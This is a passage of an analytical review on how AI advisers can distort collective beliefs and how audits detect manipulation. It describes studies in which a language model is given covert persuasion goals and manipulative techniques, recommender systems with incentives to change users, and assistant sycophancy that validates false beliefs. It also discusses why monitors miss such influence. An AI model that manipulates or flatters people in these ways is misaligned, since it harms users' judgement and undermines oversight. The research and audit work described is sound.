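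The threshold may also be harder to reach than it looks. A trust of 0.1 sounds low, but that figure assumes the AI adds up the confidence of 100 people. If it averaged their confidence, λ₁ would be 1/100 and the loop would amplify beliefs only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to scale down their trust as groups grow. For example, a poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends.

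Giving each person a separate AI would not necessarily solve the problem. With one person and one AI, lock-in requires λ₁λ₂ to exceed 1, which could happen if a chatbot's answers depended heavily on what its user believed and the user largely trusted them. Dohnány et al. describe this kind of loop in psychiatric terms, arguing that a chatbot's behavioural tendencies and a vulnerable user's cognitive biases can reinforce each other over long conversations and, in extreme cases, help bring on or maintain mental illness. This is a proposed framework about people at particular risk, so it offers little evidence about what most users would come to believe.

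Another assumption is that residents never talk to one another. In the model, conversation would make things worse, because it adds routes by which a belief can return to its source. The general version of the theorem doesn't require an AI. Eleven villagers who all trust one another at 0.11 would pass the threshold by exchanging estimates. But in real conversation, people can also say where their estimates came from. If a neighbour explains that he got his figure from the AI, the listener learns that it isn't a second opinion.

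*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who influence one another directly. Each person starts with an opinion and repeatedly moves it toward a weighted average of other people's. An AI trains on the population's opinions and feeds a synthesis back to them. The researchers measure the "learning gap", the distance between the group's eventual consensus and the estimate that makes the best use of its initial information.

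If the AI updates too quickly, no choice of training weights (how much it learns from each person) improves learning across a broad range of situations. If it updates slowly enough, some choices do. One explanation is that a slow AI keeps repeating what people thought before they influenced one another, while a fast one mostly reflects opinions that have already mixed. AI systems that train on people nearby, or on a single topic, improve learning in every situation in the model. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. This supports the case against a single adviser for everyone, for a different reason than the risk that models share errors.

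Finally, the AI might know things it didn't learn from its users. Qiu and colleagues mention this as a force against lock-in, along with fact-checking. In their theorem, the AI can take its own measurements, but above the threshold these don't help, because the echo overwhelms them too. Independent knowledge helps only if it makes the AI rely less on people. If λ₁ falls from 0.11 to 0.08, for instance, the product falls from 1.21 to 0.88 and the town's estimate can recover. An AI adviser could get independent knowledge about floods from river gauges, but it's much less clear where it could get such knowledge about whether a graveyard matters more than dry houses.

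### Evidence from chatbots

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. One topic was whether falling populations are good for future generations, and another was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a US Supreme Court justice, betrayed her ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. The same model also played an "authority", which the agents treated as an expert even though it got its views from them. In each round, every agent consulted the authority and then restated its opinion.

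After 200 rounds, the agents had converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics, on a scale where 0 and 1 were the most extreme positions. The average opinion of Ginsburg started near the middle and finished around 0.9.

The agents converged, as the hypothesis predicts, but their positions may have been extreme because of the instructions. They had to take an unambiguous position in fewer than ten words and could not call the issue complex, which makes it hard to stay moderate. They also received no new evidence, so the simulation can't show whether evidence would have made their positions less extreme.

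To study real behaviour, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. After removing apparent automated use, they extracted about five million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. They scored the diversity of a set of messages from 0 (identical concepts) to 1 (unrelated concepts). The main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

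If the loop narrows people's ideas, diversity should fall over time. It fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have learned to use the models' versatility, which would work against lock-in.

They also predicted that diversity would start to fall faster whenever a version trained on newer human data replaced an older one. On their main measure, this happened at all three replacements they could study. The result was less consistent on other measures, and the variety of topics may have increased after one replacement (*p* = 0.06).

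To check that the change was not just due to different people using the site, the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for factors such as language and conversation length. All six measures of diversity fell with each update, but only two of the falls were significant. The spread of topics, measured by entropy, fell by 0.106 (*p* = 0.035), and the difference between a user's conversations fell by 0.101 (*p* = 0.030). Each of these falls was about a seventh of the typical variation the analysis left unexplained. The result on the main measure narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.07).

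These effects are small and come from models released in 2023 and early 2024. They also concern which subjects people wrote about, and someone can ask about fewer subjects without changing her mind on any of them. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, say they do not know why diversity fell, and recommend randomised experiments.

### Small biases that grow

Some experiments have traced part of the loop with human participants. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people to judge whether groups of 12 faces, each group shown for half a second, looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

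The researchers then trained an image classifier on these answers, which classified images as "more sad" 65 per cent of the time. When new participants saw the classifier's answer after giving their own, their first answers gradually became more biased too, rising from 50 per cent "more sad" before seeing any of the classifier's answers to 61 per cent in the last block of trials.

Glickman and Sharot traced the classifier's exaggeration to noise. When they trained it on answers that were correct apart from a 3-point bias toward "sad", it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it called every group sad. If the answers are random and 53 per cent of them are "sad", always predicting "sad" is the most accurate strategy. People's moral judgements are noisy too, so an AI that learned to predict them could turn a slight majority into near unanimity, although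 a language model learns from much richer data than these labels.

Learning from other people didn't have this effect. Participants who trained on the first group's answers were about as biased as that group, and people who then saw these participants' answers did not become more biased. People also deferred more to the AI, changing their answer 33 per cent of the time when it disagreed with them, compared with 11 per cent when another person did. Part of this difference came from believing the answers were an AI's, since people deferred almost as often to human answers that the researchers had labelled as an AI's.

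In another experiment, people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving right. A biased algorithm made their own estimates more biased, and an accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two had equally large effects, but people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. This gives some support to Qiu and colleagues' assumption that people don't notice the loop, but it also shows that the same process makes people more accurate when the AI is accurate.

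The researchers found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85 per cent of the pictures showed white men. People who saw these pictures became more likely to pick a white man as the probable financial manager from six faces, while people who saw abstract patterns did not.

The face experiment covers one trip round the loop, from people to an AI and back to other people. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second classifier on the newly biased answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would have kept growing or levelled off. Practice also worked against the bias. In the first group, it was largest at the start (57 per cent) and mostly disappeared as people corrected themselves (52 per cent). The classifier had learned from the early answers as well as the later ones, so it passed on a bias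 that the people who gave them were already losing.

### When people stop contributing

Accurate AI advice could cause a different problem by giving people less reason to learn for themselves. Before AI, a resident who wanted to know how high to raise her floor had to read about floods, and she might then add a note about her own street to the town's flood log. With an AI adviser, she gets a good answer about her house without that reading and adds nothing to the log. If everyone does this, the log goes out of date, and the town has less and less evidence to check its beliefs against.

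Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this process in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. Good decisions require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an investor, who has to understand shares and bonds but also her own tolerance for risk. People usually learn both kinds of knowledge together, and in doing so add a little to what the community knows. When an AI supplies the personal knowledge, people put less effort into learning and so add less to the shared knowledge.

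In the model, general knowledge eventually vanishes if the AI's advice is accurate enough and people reduce their effort enough in response, even though each person still receives excellent personal advice. People are therefore best off with AI of intermediate accuracy. Better ways of pooling the general knowledge people produce always help, and make the collapse less likely. These are theoretical results from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

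Critics have questioned most of the model's assumptions. Robbins's response, *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that everyone in a given period of the model is alike and that generations do not overlap. Real communities include older people who learned before the new tools arrived and can pass on what they know. Robbins argues that adding them would change the model's main results about stability. However, they might only delay the collapse if nobody in later generations learns in the old way.

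*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) raises five objections to the model, including that earlier technologies prompted similar alarms and that the proposed remedy is politically unrealistic. Another is that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. If AI systems can add reliable entries to the flood log, it need not go out of date when residents stop writing in it. For a society reflecting on its values, this objection holds only if AI can also contribute the kind of insight people gain from working through their own moral problems. A further objection is that nobody has measured how sharply people reduce their effort when AI advice improves. In the model, the collapse happens only if they reduce it a lot.

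## Can an audit built to find manipulators detect distortion that has none?

If feedback loops can make a sincere society certain of a wrong answer, that society has a reason to audit its deliberation by systematically checking for influences that undermine its conclusions. Researchers and regulators already have several ways to audit AI systems and online platforms, but most are designed to catch manipulators. Whether these audits would also catch an honest mistake depends partly on what counts as manipulation.

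### Does manipulation require intent?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, roughly groups most theories by whether they treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure. Noggle's own 1996 account is in the trickery group. It defines manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) calls Noggle's account "influencer-centered" because it depends on what the influencer intends. On this view, the clerk who arranges the binder to turn the panel against the dam is a manipulator and the clerk who files alphabetically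 is not, even if panel members give too much attention to the same dozen submissions in both cases.

Other philosophers require less. Marcia Baron thinks you act manipulatively if you aim to get someone to do what you want and are reckless about how you do it, even if you are unaware of having this aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. In Manne's telling, the presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan never consciously intends that.

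Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, defines manipulation without requiring an intention to lead someone astray. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he argues that a person acts manipulatively if he aims to make you do, think or feel something and disregards whether his method reveals any reasons you may have for it. A car salesman who appeals to your pride may be right that you should buy the car, but he is still manipulating you if he would have made the same appeal whether or not it helped you see why. Klenk originally called this disregard carelessness. He now calls it indifference because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "careless" suggested lazy people when many manipulators plan with great care.

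This definition seems well suited to algorithms. In another paper, Klenk argues that newsfeed algorithms manipulate people because their influence is not intended to reveal users' reasons. But the definition still requires an aim. Although the honest clerk is indifferent to whether alphabetical order brings out the reasons for or against the dam, she isn't trying to sway the panel's vote.

The company that runs the discussion platform keeps whichever layout holds users longest, so under Klenk's definition it may be manipulating them into staying. It isn't manipulating them into the moral view that the layout happens to favour, because nobody aims to promote that view. Auditors who applied the definition could therefore correctly find manipulation and still miss the distortion.

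Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, objects to analysing such influence as manipulation, because standard accounts presuppose an intention or attitude that nobody can identify in many cases of algorithmic curation. Another option, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists for algorithms, is to deny that manipulation requires any state of mind. The binder might then count as manipulative, but a finding of manipulation would no longer imply that there was anyone to stop.

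### Four criteria for AI systems

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, ask what researchers could measure when an AI system influences people in ways its designers never intended. They describe four criteria that a definition might use:

- Incentive: changing people's behaviour or mental states would increase the reward the system receives in training.
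- Intent: people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Harm: the influence leaves the person worse off.

Researchers disagree about how to measure intent, but a definition of manipulation that leaves it out may cover too much. A system that is still learning may try actions at random, and one of these might be covert, harmful and well rewarded. If the definition doesn't require intent, that action would count as manipulation even if the system never repeated it.

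Covertness is hard to measure because people can be wrong about what influenced them. Asking them whether a system changed their behaviour may also prompt them to say yes.

Measuring harm requires a comparison, because people's views change anyway and many changes are good, as when the news keeps someone informed. Researchers can try to estimate how a person's views would have shifted without a recommender system, but they have to decide whether "without" means a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no platform. If people would have become more polarised without the system, it is also unclear why that outcome should be the standard.

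Covertness and harm concern the person influenced, so an honest process could arguably satisfy both. Readers of the alphabetical binder don't realise that the order affects them, and the order may lead them to a decision that damages their town. Incentive and intent concern the source of the influence, which is where most audits begin.

### One survey, counted twice

Suppose two equally competent teams estimate how high the next great flood will rise. One says 4 metres and the other says 6, so the best combined estimate is 5. The riverbank can hold back 4.8 metres, and the town has agreed to build the dam if it expects a higher flood than that.

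Forty farmers read about the 4-metre estimate in the local paper and send the council the same short letter, which gives the figure but doesn't mention the survey. The town's AI adviser sensibly treats the forty letters as one source, but it doesn't detect that this source repeats the first survey. It averages 4, 4 and 6 and reports about 4.7 metres, so the town decides against the dam. If the letters had mentioned the survey, the town would have built the dam.

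This is a single-step version of the error that drives Qiu and colleagues' feedback model. Everyone involved is honest, and the town has reached the wrong conclusion by its own rule. Auditors might look for a manipulator in at least four ways.

### Goals and incentives

Auditors can start with what the adviser's training rewarded. Carroll and colleagues describe a common tool for this, the causal influence diagram, which shows the system's decisions, the facts about the world that those decisions affect, and the outcomes that training rewards. If a path runs from the decisions through people's opinions to the reward, the system has an incentive to change those opinions. For instance, a recommender system rewarded over many sessions has an incentive to make its users easier to engage later.

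If the flood adviser's trainers rewarded it only for predicting past floods accurately, no such path exists, and the auditors find nothing. If they trained it on residents' ratings, a path runs from its answers through residents' opinions to its reward, and the auditors will correctly report an incentive to please people. But that incentive didn't cause the double count, so the auditors would be wrong to blame the company that trained the adviser for the flood estimate. Carroll and colleagues stress that a system can have an incentive and never act on it, perhaps because it had too little data or training to learn how.

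The auditors could also check for intent. Carroll and colleagues summarise a definition by their co-author Henry Ashton that draws on criminal law. A system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. The adviser could have given another figure, and it might even have foreseen the vote. But it gained nothing from the town's decision, so under this definition it did not intend that decision.

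Outsiders can rarely check incentives or intent, because most platforms keep their recommender systems secret and a company has little reason to help researchers prove that its product manipulates people. These audits can still prevent harm, since changing a system's incentives may stop it from learning to manipulate. But they don't examine how the adviser combines its sources.

### Manipulative techniques

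Other audits search for manipulative techniques in what a system writes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026), a Google DeepMind study of this kind, reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements, and rated their view from 0 to 100.

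About two thirds of them then discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, for at least five exchanges. The researchers gave the model a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy. They told it to use particular manipulative techniques in one condition, and in the other only to pursue the goal, without deceiving the participant or inventing facts. The remaining participants read information cards that favoured one side. Afterwards everyone gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

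A language model then searched the public-policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of Gemini's responses when the researchers had told Gemini to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when they had given it only the covert goal.

Using more of these techniques didn't reliably make the model more persuasive. On public policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. On investments, the version with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening views that people already leaned toward, but not at reversing views. On supplements, that version did reverse more views, while the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening them. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief,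 and maligning other groups with more, but the techniques may not have caused these differences. For example, a model might use guilt because someone was already resisting. Even so, counting techniques would be a poor way for auditors to judge how much a conversation changed anyone's beliefs.

The experiments reveal even less about distortion with no manipulator, because Gemini had a side to argue for in both conditions and the cards were one-sided too. Comparing Gemini with the cards shows how much more effect the chatbot had, but not the effect of any bias they share. Akbulut and colleagues also acknowledge that studying one-to-one conversations only partly addresses concerns about manipulating groups or whole societies.

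In the flood case, the adviser tells residents that two of its three sources expect about 4 metres and that the average is 4.7. It uses none of the eight techniques, so the auditors find nothing. If they also searched residents' messages, they would flag a woman who nearly drowned in the last flood and wrote that children will die if the town doesn't build the dam. She is appealing to fear, but she had no part in the mistake and may well be right about the danger.

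A different list of techniques could do better. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) proposes ten categories of "hidden intentions", a term it uses for patterns in a system's behaviour without assuming that the system has a mind. One category covers false impressions of consensus, and the adviser's "two of three sources" arguably fits. An auditor who then asked where each source got its figure would discover the double count, but one who took "intentions" literally might instead ask why the adviser wanted residents to believe in a consensus.

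Srivastav and colleagues also found that such searches become unreliable when the behaviour is rare, because false alarms far outnumber real cases. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains manipulation, and a detector catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 that contain manipulation and 4,995 that don't, so about 98 per cent of its flags would be wrong.

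An audit that searches for manipulative techniques can miss even deliberate manipulation. The political scientist William Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for arranging a situation so that you win, as politicians do when they gerrymander. The crooked clerk does this when he reorders the binder, without having to write any manipulative sentences.

### Coordinated accounts

Investigators at social media companies and universities look for groups of accounts that secretly work together. They compare when accounts post, what they share and how closely their wording matches. A positive finding is a network with someone behind it, such as a government or a marketing firm, so the investigators then try to trace any suspiciously similar group to whoever runs it.

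The forty farmers would stand out at once, because they sent identical letters in the same week. An investigator who rang a few of them would learn that they are real people who read the same newspaper. Without those calls, the investigator might report a campaign against the dam and name the farmers' association as its organiser.

If the council then threw out the letters, the adviser would average 4 and 6, and the town would get the right estimate, but the number of letters hadn't caused the mistake. The adviser counted all forty as one source, so a letter from one farmer would have had the same effect, and anyone looking for a network would have missed it.

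### Tests for agency

The audits so far look for signs that a manipulator might leave behind. A more direct approach is to test whether anything in the system is pursuing the outcome. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

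The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3.

Now an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time and lets the mouse learn this. A mouse that wants cheese will start going left. The experimenter can also arrange for the mouse to get cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues change one part of the system at a time like this to work out which parts are decisions and what those decisions are for.

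To test the flood adviser, auditors could let it learn that a higher estimate now turns residents against the dam. An adviser trying to stop the dam would then raise its estimate. The honest adviser still reports 4.7 metres. The auditors correctly conclude that it wasn't trying to influence the vote, but the town still has the wrong estimate.

This audit is the best of the four at telling the crooked clerk from the honest one, because it checks what each would do if the order didn't affect the vote. But it can also find an agent where nobody has a plan, because the result depends on whether the auditors include the process that created the system.

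Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a trained AI system that no longer learns usually isn't an agent on this definition, but its training process is.

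A selection process can pass the test for the same reason. Suppose the town picks a new adviser every year from several that combine sources differently. Residents like reassuring forecasts, so the town tends to keep advisers that happen to count low estimates twice and drop those that count high ones twice. This can happen even though no adviser is trying to please anyone and no resident wants a wrong forecast. If residents had preferred alarming forecasts, different advisers would have survived. The adviser and the yearly choice together therefore adapt to the effects of the forecasts much as the mouse adapts to the position of the cheese, and auditors could report an agent that seeks popularity. They could also report the field in Smaldino and McElreath's model as an agent. Careless laboratories spread in that model because they published more, and other methods would have spread if something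 else had determined which laboratories were copied.

Whether this is a false alarm depends on what the auditors want to know. Kenton and colleagues think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, and one could say the same of an adviser and the process that selects them. The finding would be useful if it led the town to change how it picks advisers, but it would do harm if people took "agent" to mean "culprit" and dismissed this year's adviser, since residents would choose the next one the same way.

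Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies the right agents and goals, with no false alarms, under five assumptions. One is that only decisions adapt to their consequences the way the mouse's do. Selection arguably breaks this assumption, since a population of advisers can adapt without anyone deciding that it should. Another is that experimenters can alter each part of the system as they like and let any agents respond. This is feasible with a mouse or a software simulation, but with a civilisation's values it could mean rerunning centuries of selection under different rules.

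### Laws that look at effects

Some regulators and researchers look at what a system does to people, whether or not anyone intended it. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour. Because the ban includes the words "or the effect", a regulator doesn't always have to prove that anyone intended the distortion.

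The word "purposefully", however, seems to require intent. Before the law was final, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) interpreted it that way, separating purposeful manipulation from the incidental kind. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that regulators could attribute intent to an AI system based on what its designers or users wanted, what the product is for, or what effects people could have foreseen, a test that resembles negligence. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban can also cover a system that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learned to game human feedback, even if nobody wanted it to.

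So the ban can cover some manipulation that has no human manipulator. But besides having an effect, the system must also use one of the listed techniques, appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The flood adviser probably falls outside the ban, because it made an error and used no technique. A lawyer could argue that presenting one survey as two sources is deceptive, and a flood could certainly cause significant harm. But if an honest mistake were enough, almost any inaccurate AI system used for important decisions could fall under the ban. The law also covers only AI, so it doesn't apply to a human clerk who makes the same mistake. Akbulut and colleagues point out that minor harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, which regulators may find hard to address case by case.

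The EU's Digital Services Act is better suited to distortion that comes from how a platform works, because its requirements apply whether or not anyone is manipulating users. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. They must consider how the design of their recommender systems contributes to those risks, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and undergo an independent audit every year. If a feed shifted opinions as X's algorithm did in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, the platform could not dismiss the shift just because no employee had intended it.

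However, each company makes the first assessment of its own service, and the law doesn't define healthy civic discourse precisely enough to show which shifts in opinion are harmful. Auditors could easily treat a conclusion they dislike as a sign of distortion. Sarah Skwire made a similar complaint about a book on manipulative marketing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She accused its authors of suspecting manipulation mainly because poorer people made choices that the authors thought irrational.

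Assessments under the law also cover only one service at a time. In the flood case, the estimate travelled from a survey to a newspaper, then a letter, then an AI adviser. Each could pass its own assessment, because the error arose only when the adviser combined the information from the others. A long reflection would have the same problem on a larger scale, because ideas would move through many institutions over centuries.

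### Disempowerment in real conversations

In January 2026 Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud published *Who's in Charge?*, a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They used AI classifiers to look for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. A conversation could count even if nobody was manipulating anyone. For example, it could count if a user thought everyone was persecuting him and Claude warmly agreed, even if Claude was only trying to be supportive.

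Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They were more common when people discussed personal matters such as relationships. Some users asked for complete messages to send to a partner or relative and appeared to send them word for word. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. This suggests that auditors can't rely on users to report the problem, and that training models only on users' approval might make it worse.

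The study measures potential, because researchers who see only a conversation usually can't tell what the person went on to believe or do. It also covers only one assistant, and its classifiers judge each conversation separately. A resident who asks the flood adviser how high the river will rise might get a calm answer with a figure and three sources, two of which are the same survey. A classifier couldn't tell from the conversation that a source had been counted twice.

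## What would an audit measure if it did not look for a manipulator?

The audits that missed the double-counted survey looked for signs that someone, or something, was trying to influence people. Auditors could instead check what the conclusion depends on. If the conclusion changes with something that should make no difference, the process is distorted, whether or not anyone intended that. Researchers have already tried something close to each of the five tests below.

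### Changing the order

In the simplest test, auditors randomly assign comparable groups to discuss the same issues in one of two orders. They then measure *D*, the gap between the average conclusions under the two orders, as in the dam panel test.

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects*, describe an experiment of this kind inside a deliberative poll near New Haven, Connecticut, in 2002. Sixteen small groups, with 132 people in all, discussed whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses. Half the groups began with the airport and half with revenue sharing. They swapped issues in the afternoon and discussed both again the next morning. Average opinions, on scales from −1 to 1, changed as follows:

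| Opinion | First issue | Start | After first session | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For expanding passenger flights over ending them | Airport | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| | Revenue | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| For non-mandatory revenue sharing over local control | Airport | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| | Revenue | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Farrar and colleagues measured how much the discussions themselves changed opinions, so they did not test whether the order affected people's final opinions. Their figures show no clear sign that it did. On the airport, the gap between the two halves grew from 0.08 to 0.19, an increase of 0.11, which is about the size of its standard error. On revenue sharing, the two halves ended almost level. According to a note in the published version, *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects* (2010), the same sharing option would have won a head-to-head vote against each of the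 others under either order. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Auditors could also raise a false alarm by measuring opinions too early. After the first session, the two halves were 0.25 apart on revenue sharing, because only one of them had discussed it. Auditors who stopped there would have reported an effect that was gone by the next day. Discussing one issue may also prepare people for the other. At the end, people who had begun with revenue sharing answered 67 per cent of the factual questions about it correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the rest. If the two groups' opinions had also differed, this difference in knowledge might have been part of the reason.

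### Running groups in parallel

*D* is an average, so it can be zero even if chance events early on decide what each group concludes. To check for that, auditors can run many isolated groups under identical conditions and measure how far apart they end up. The groups will differ somewhat even before discussion. If a town is evenly divided over the dam, initial support will vary across randomly chosen panels of 12 with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If the panels finish with a standard deviation of 35 points, discussion has widened their differences.

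The parallel-world experiments with songs and political opinions used this design. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) tested the same groups twice. They reconvened online juries to judge similar cases and changed the members' pseudonyms so that people wouldn't realise they had deliberated together before. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that the experiment had 1,403 participants and 259 trials. The juries were as consistent as individuals, although earlier research had suggested that chance remarks would lead a jury to different decisions each time.

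A wide spread can have innocent causes. If panels have to reach a consensus, each ends up at 0 or 100 per cent, which makes small differences look large. Or one panel may think of a good argument that nobody else considered. Auditors could check for this by giving every panel the others' arguments, without their votes, and letting the panels meet again. If they then agree, they probably differed at first because each had happened to hear different arguments.

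### Exchanging advisers

Auditors can detect unequal AI advisers by swapping them and measuring how much each side's share of the arguments changes. In the earlier example, the swap cut the dam's share from 60 per cent to 40.

DeliberationBench, the earlier test of six AI models, is similar, but it measured individual users' opinions rather than a group's conclusion. Experiments on groups tend to vary whether an AI takes part, or what it does. In one of the largest, 671 Finns were randomly assigned to discuss drug policy and fuel taxes face to face with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or online with an automated one. In all three settings, opinion moved towards a more liberal drug policy and away from cutting fuel taxes. Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, an announcement by one of the organisers, quotes a researcher as saying that the setting did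 not seem to affect opinions significantly, but it gives no figures for the shifts.

In *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues describe a newer Finnish experiment, from spring 2026, in which about 400 students discussed AI in higher education. The researchers varied independently whether AI helped the students learn about the topic and whether it helped integrate their viewpoints. Auditors need this kind of design because an adviser could teach people well and still summarise their views badly.

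Swapping advisers produces a false alarm when one of them is more accurate. If one has read the river gauges and the other hasn't, the panels they advise should reach different conclusions about floods. Auditors would have to find out which claims caused the difference and whether they were true.

### Tracing claims to their sources

None of the audits in the flood case found that the farmers' figure came from the first survey. Auditors could have discovered this by tracing each claim to its evidence and comparing the number of apparent sources with the number of independent ones. The flood adviser appeared to have three sources, but only two were independent.

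Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, did this for the claim that a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease also injures the muscles of people with a muscle-wasting condition. He mapped the citations among all 242 papers on it in a large database. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a blog about academic publishing, four of the most authoritative papers came from one laboratory, and two of those used the same data without citing each other. A similar analysis, *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*, found that five of the six most-cited researchers on swimming pools and childhood asthma worked in the same research group.

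Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, traced two well-known claims through 3,693 documents: that irrigation produces 40 per cent of the world's crops, and that it takes 70 per cent of the fresh water people withdraw. Only about 1.5 per cent of the documents cited for these figures contained original data. Between 60 and 80 per cent of citation paths ended in a document that gave no evidence or didn't contain the figure. The earliest original source for the 40 per cent was an estimate of how much of the world's *grain* would have to come from irrigation in 2000. Authors also dropped qualifications as they copied the figures, so "40–45 per cent" became 40.

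The figures may still be right. From the available data, Puy and colleagues estimate that irrigation accounts for 18 to 50 per cent of grain production (based on wheat and maize) and 45 to 90 per cent of water withdrawals. Both figures fall within those ranges. Another 11 per cent of the citation paths ended in documents that the researchers could not obtain, some of which may contain good evidence. A broken citation path is therefore a reason to recheck a claim, but auditors would raise a false alarm if they treated it as a refutation.

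Tracing is also less useful for moral arguments. A thousand people who repeat one flood survey have one piece of evidence between them, whereas people who repeat one argument about fairness may each have thought it through and found it sound. Auditors could trace the argument's source, but they would also need to know whether people had checked the argument or just trusted someone who had.

### Separating status from argument

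The last test asks whether some people have more influence than their arguments explain. Let *m* be how far a group moves towards a speaker's position, *q* a grade for the quality of her arguments, and *s* her status, or her access to something others lack, such as the moderator's chair. Auditors can estimate

*m* = *a* + *bq* + *cs*

across many speakers and groups. If *c* is positive, people with high status move groups further than others whose arguments got the same grade.

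The domination measure in *Deliberative Distortions?* covers part of this but does not account for the quality of people's arguments. In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) propose a statistical method for measuring persuasion within small groups and apply it to a large randomised experiment. Auditors could use such a method to estimate *m*.

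Grading arguments is the weak point of such an audit. Suppose engineers move panels 10 points further than other speakers, entirely because their arguments are better. If the graders detect only 60 per cent of the difference in quality, the other 4 points will look like an effect of status. Conversely, graders who are impressed by educated language will give high-status speakers better grades, which makes their extra influence look deserved. And if a speaker's arguments are better because she has a better AI adviser, controlling for quality hides the adviser's effect.

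An experiment can avoid grading by keeping the arguments the same and changing who presents them. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two similar experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people. In 10-minute group chats, ArgumentBot asked whether people had considered a particular argument and added a short explanation that two of the researchers had prepared. The researchers presented the bot as an ordinary participant, a moderator, an AI participant or an AI moderator, depending on the group. They were studying the discussion itself, but auditors could use the same design to measure whether people are more likely to accept an argument when a moderator makes it.

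### What the tests cover

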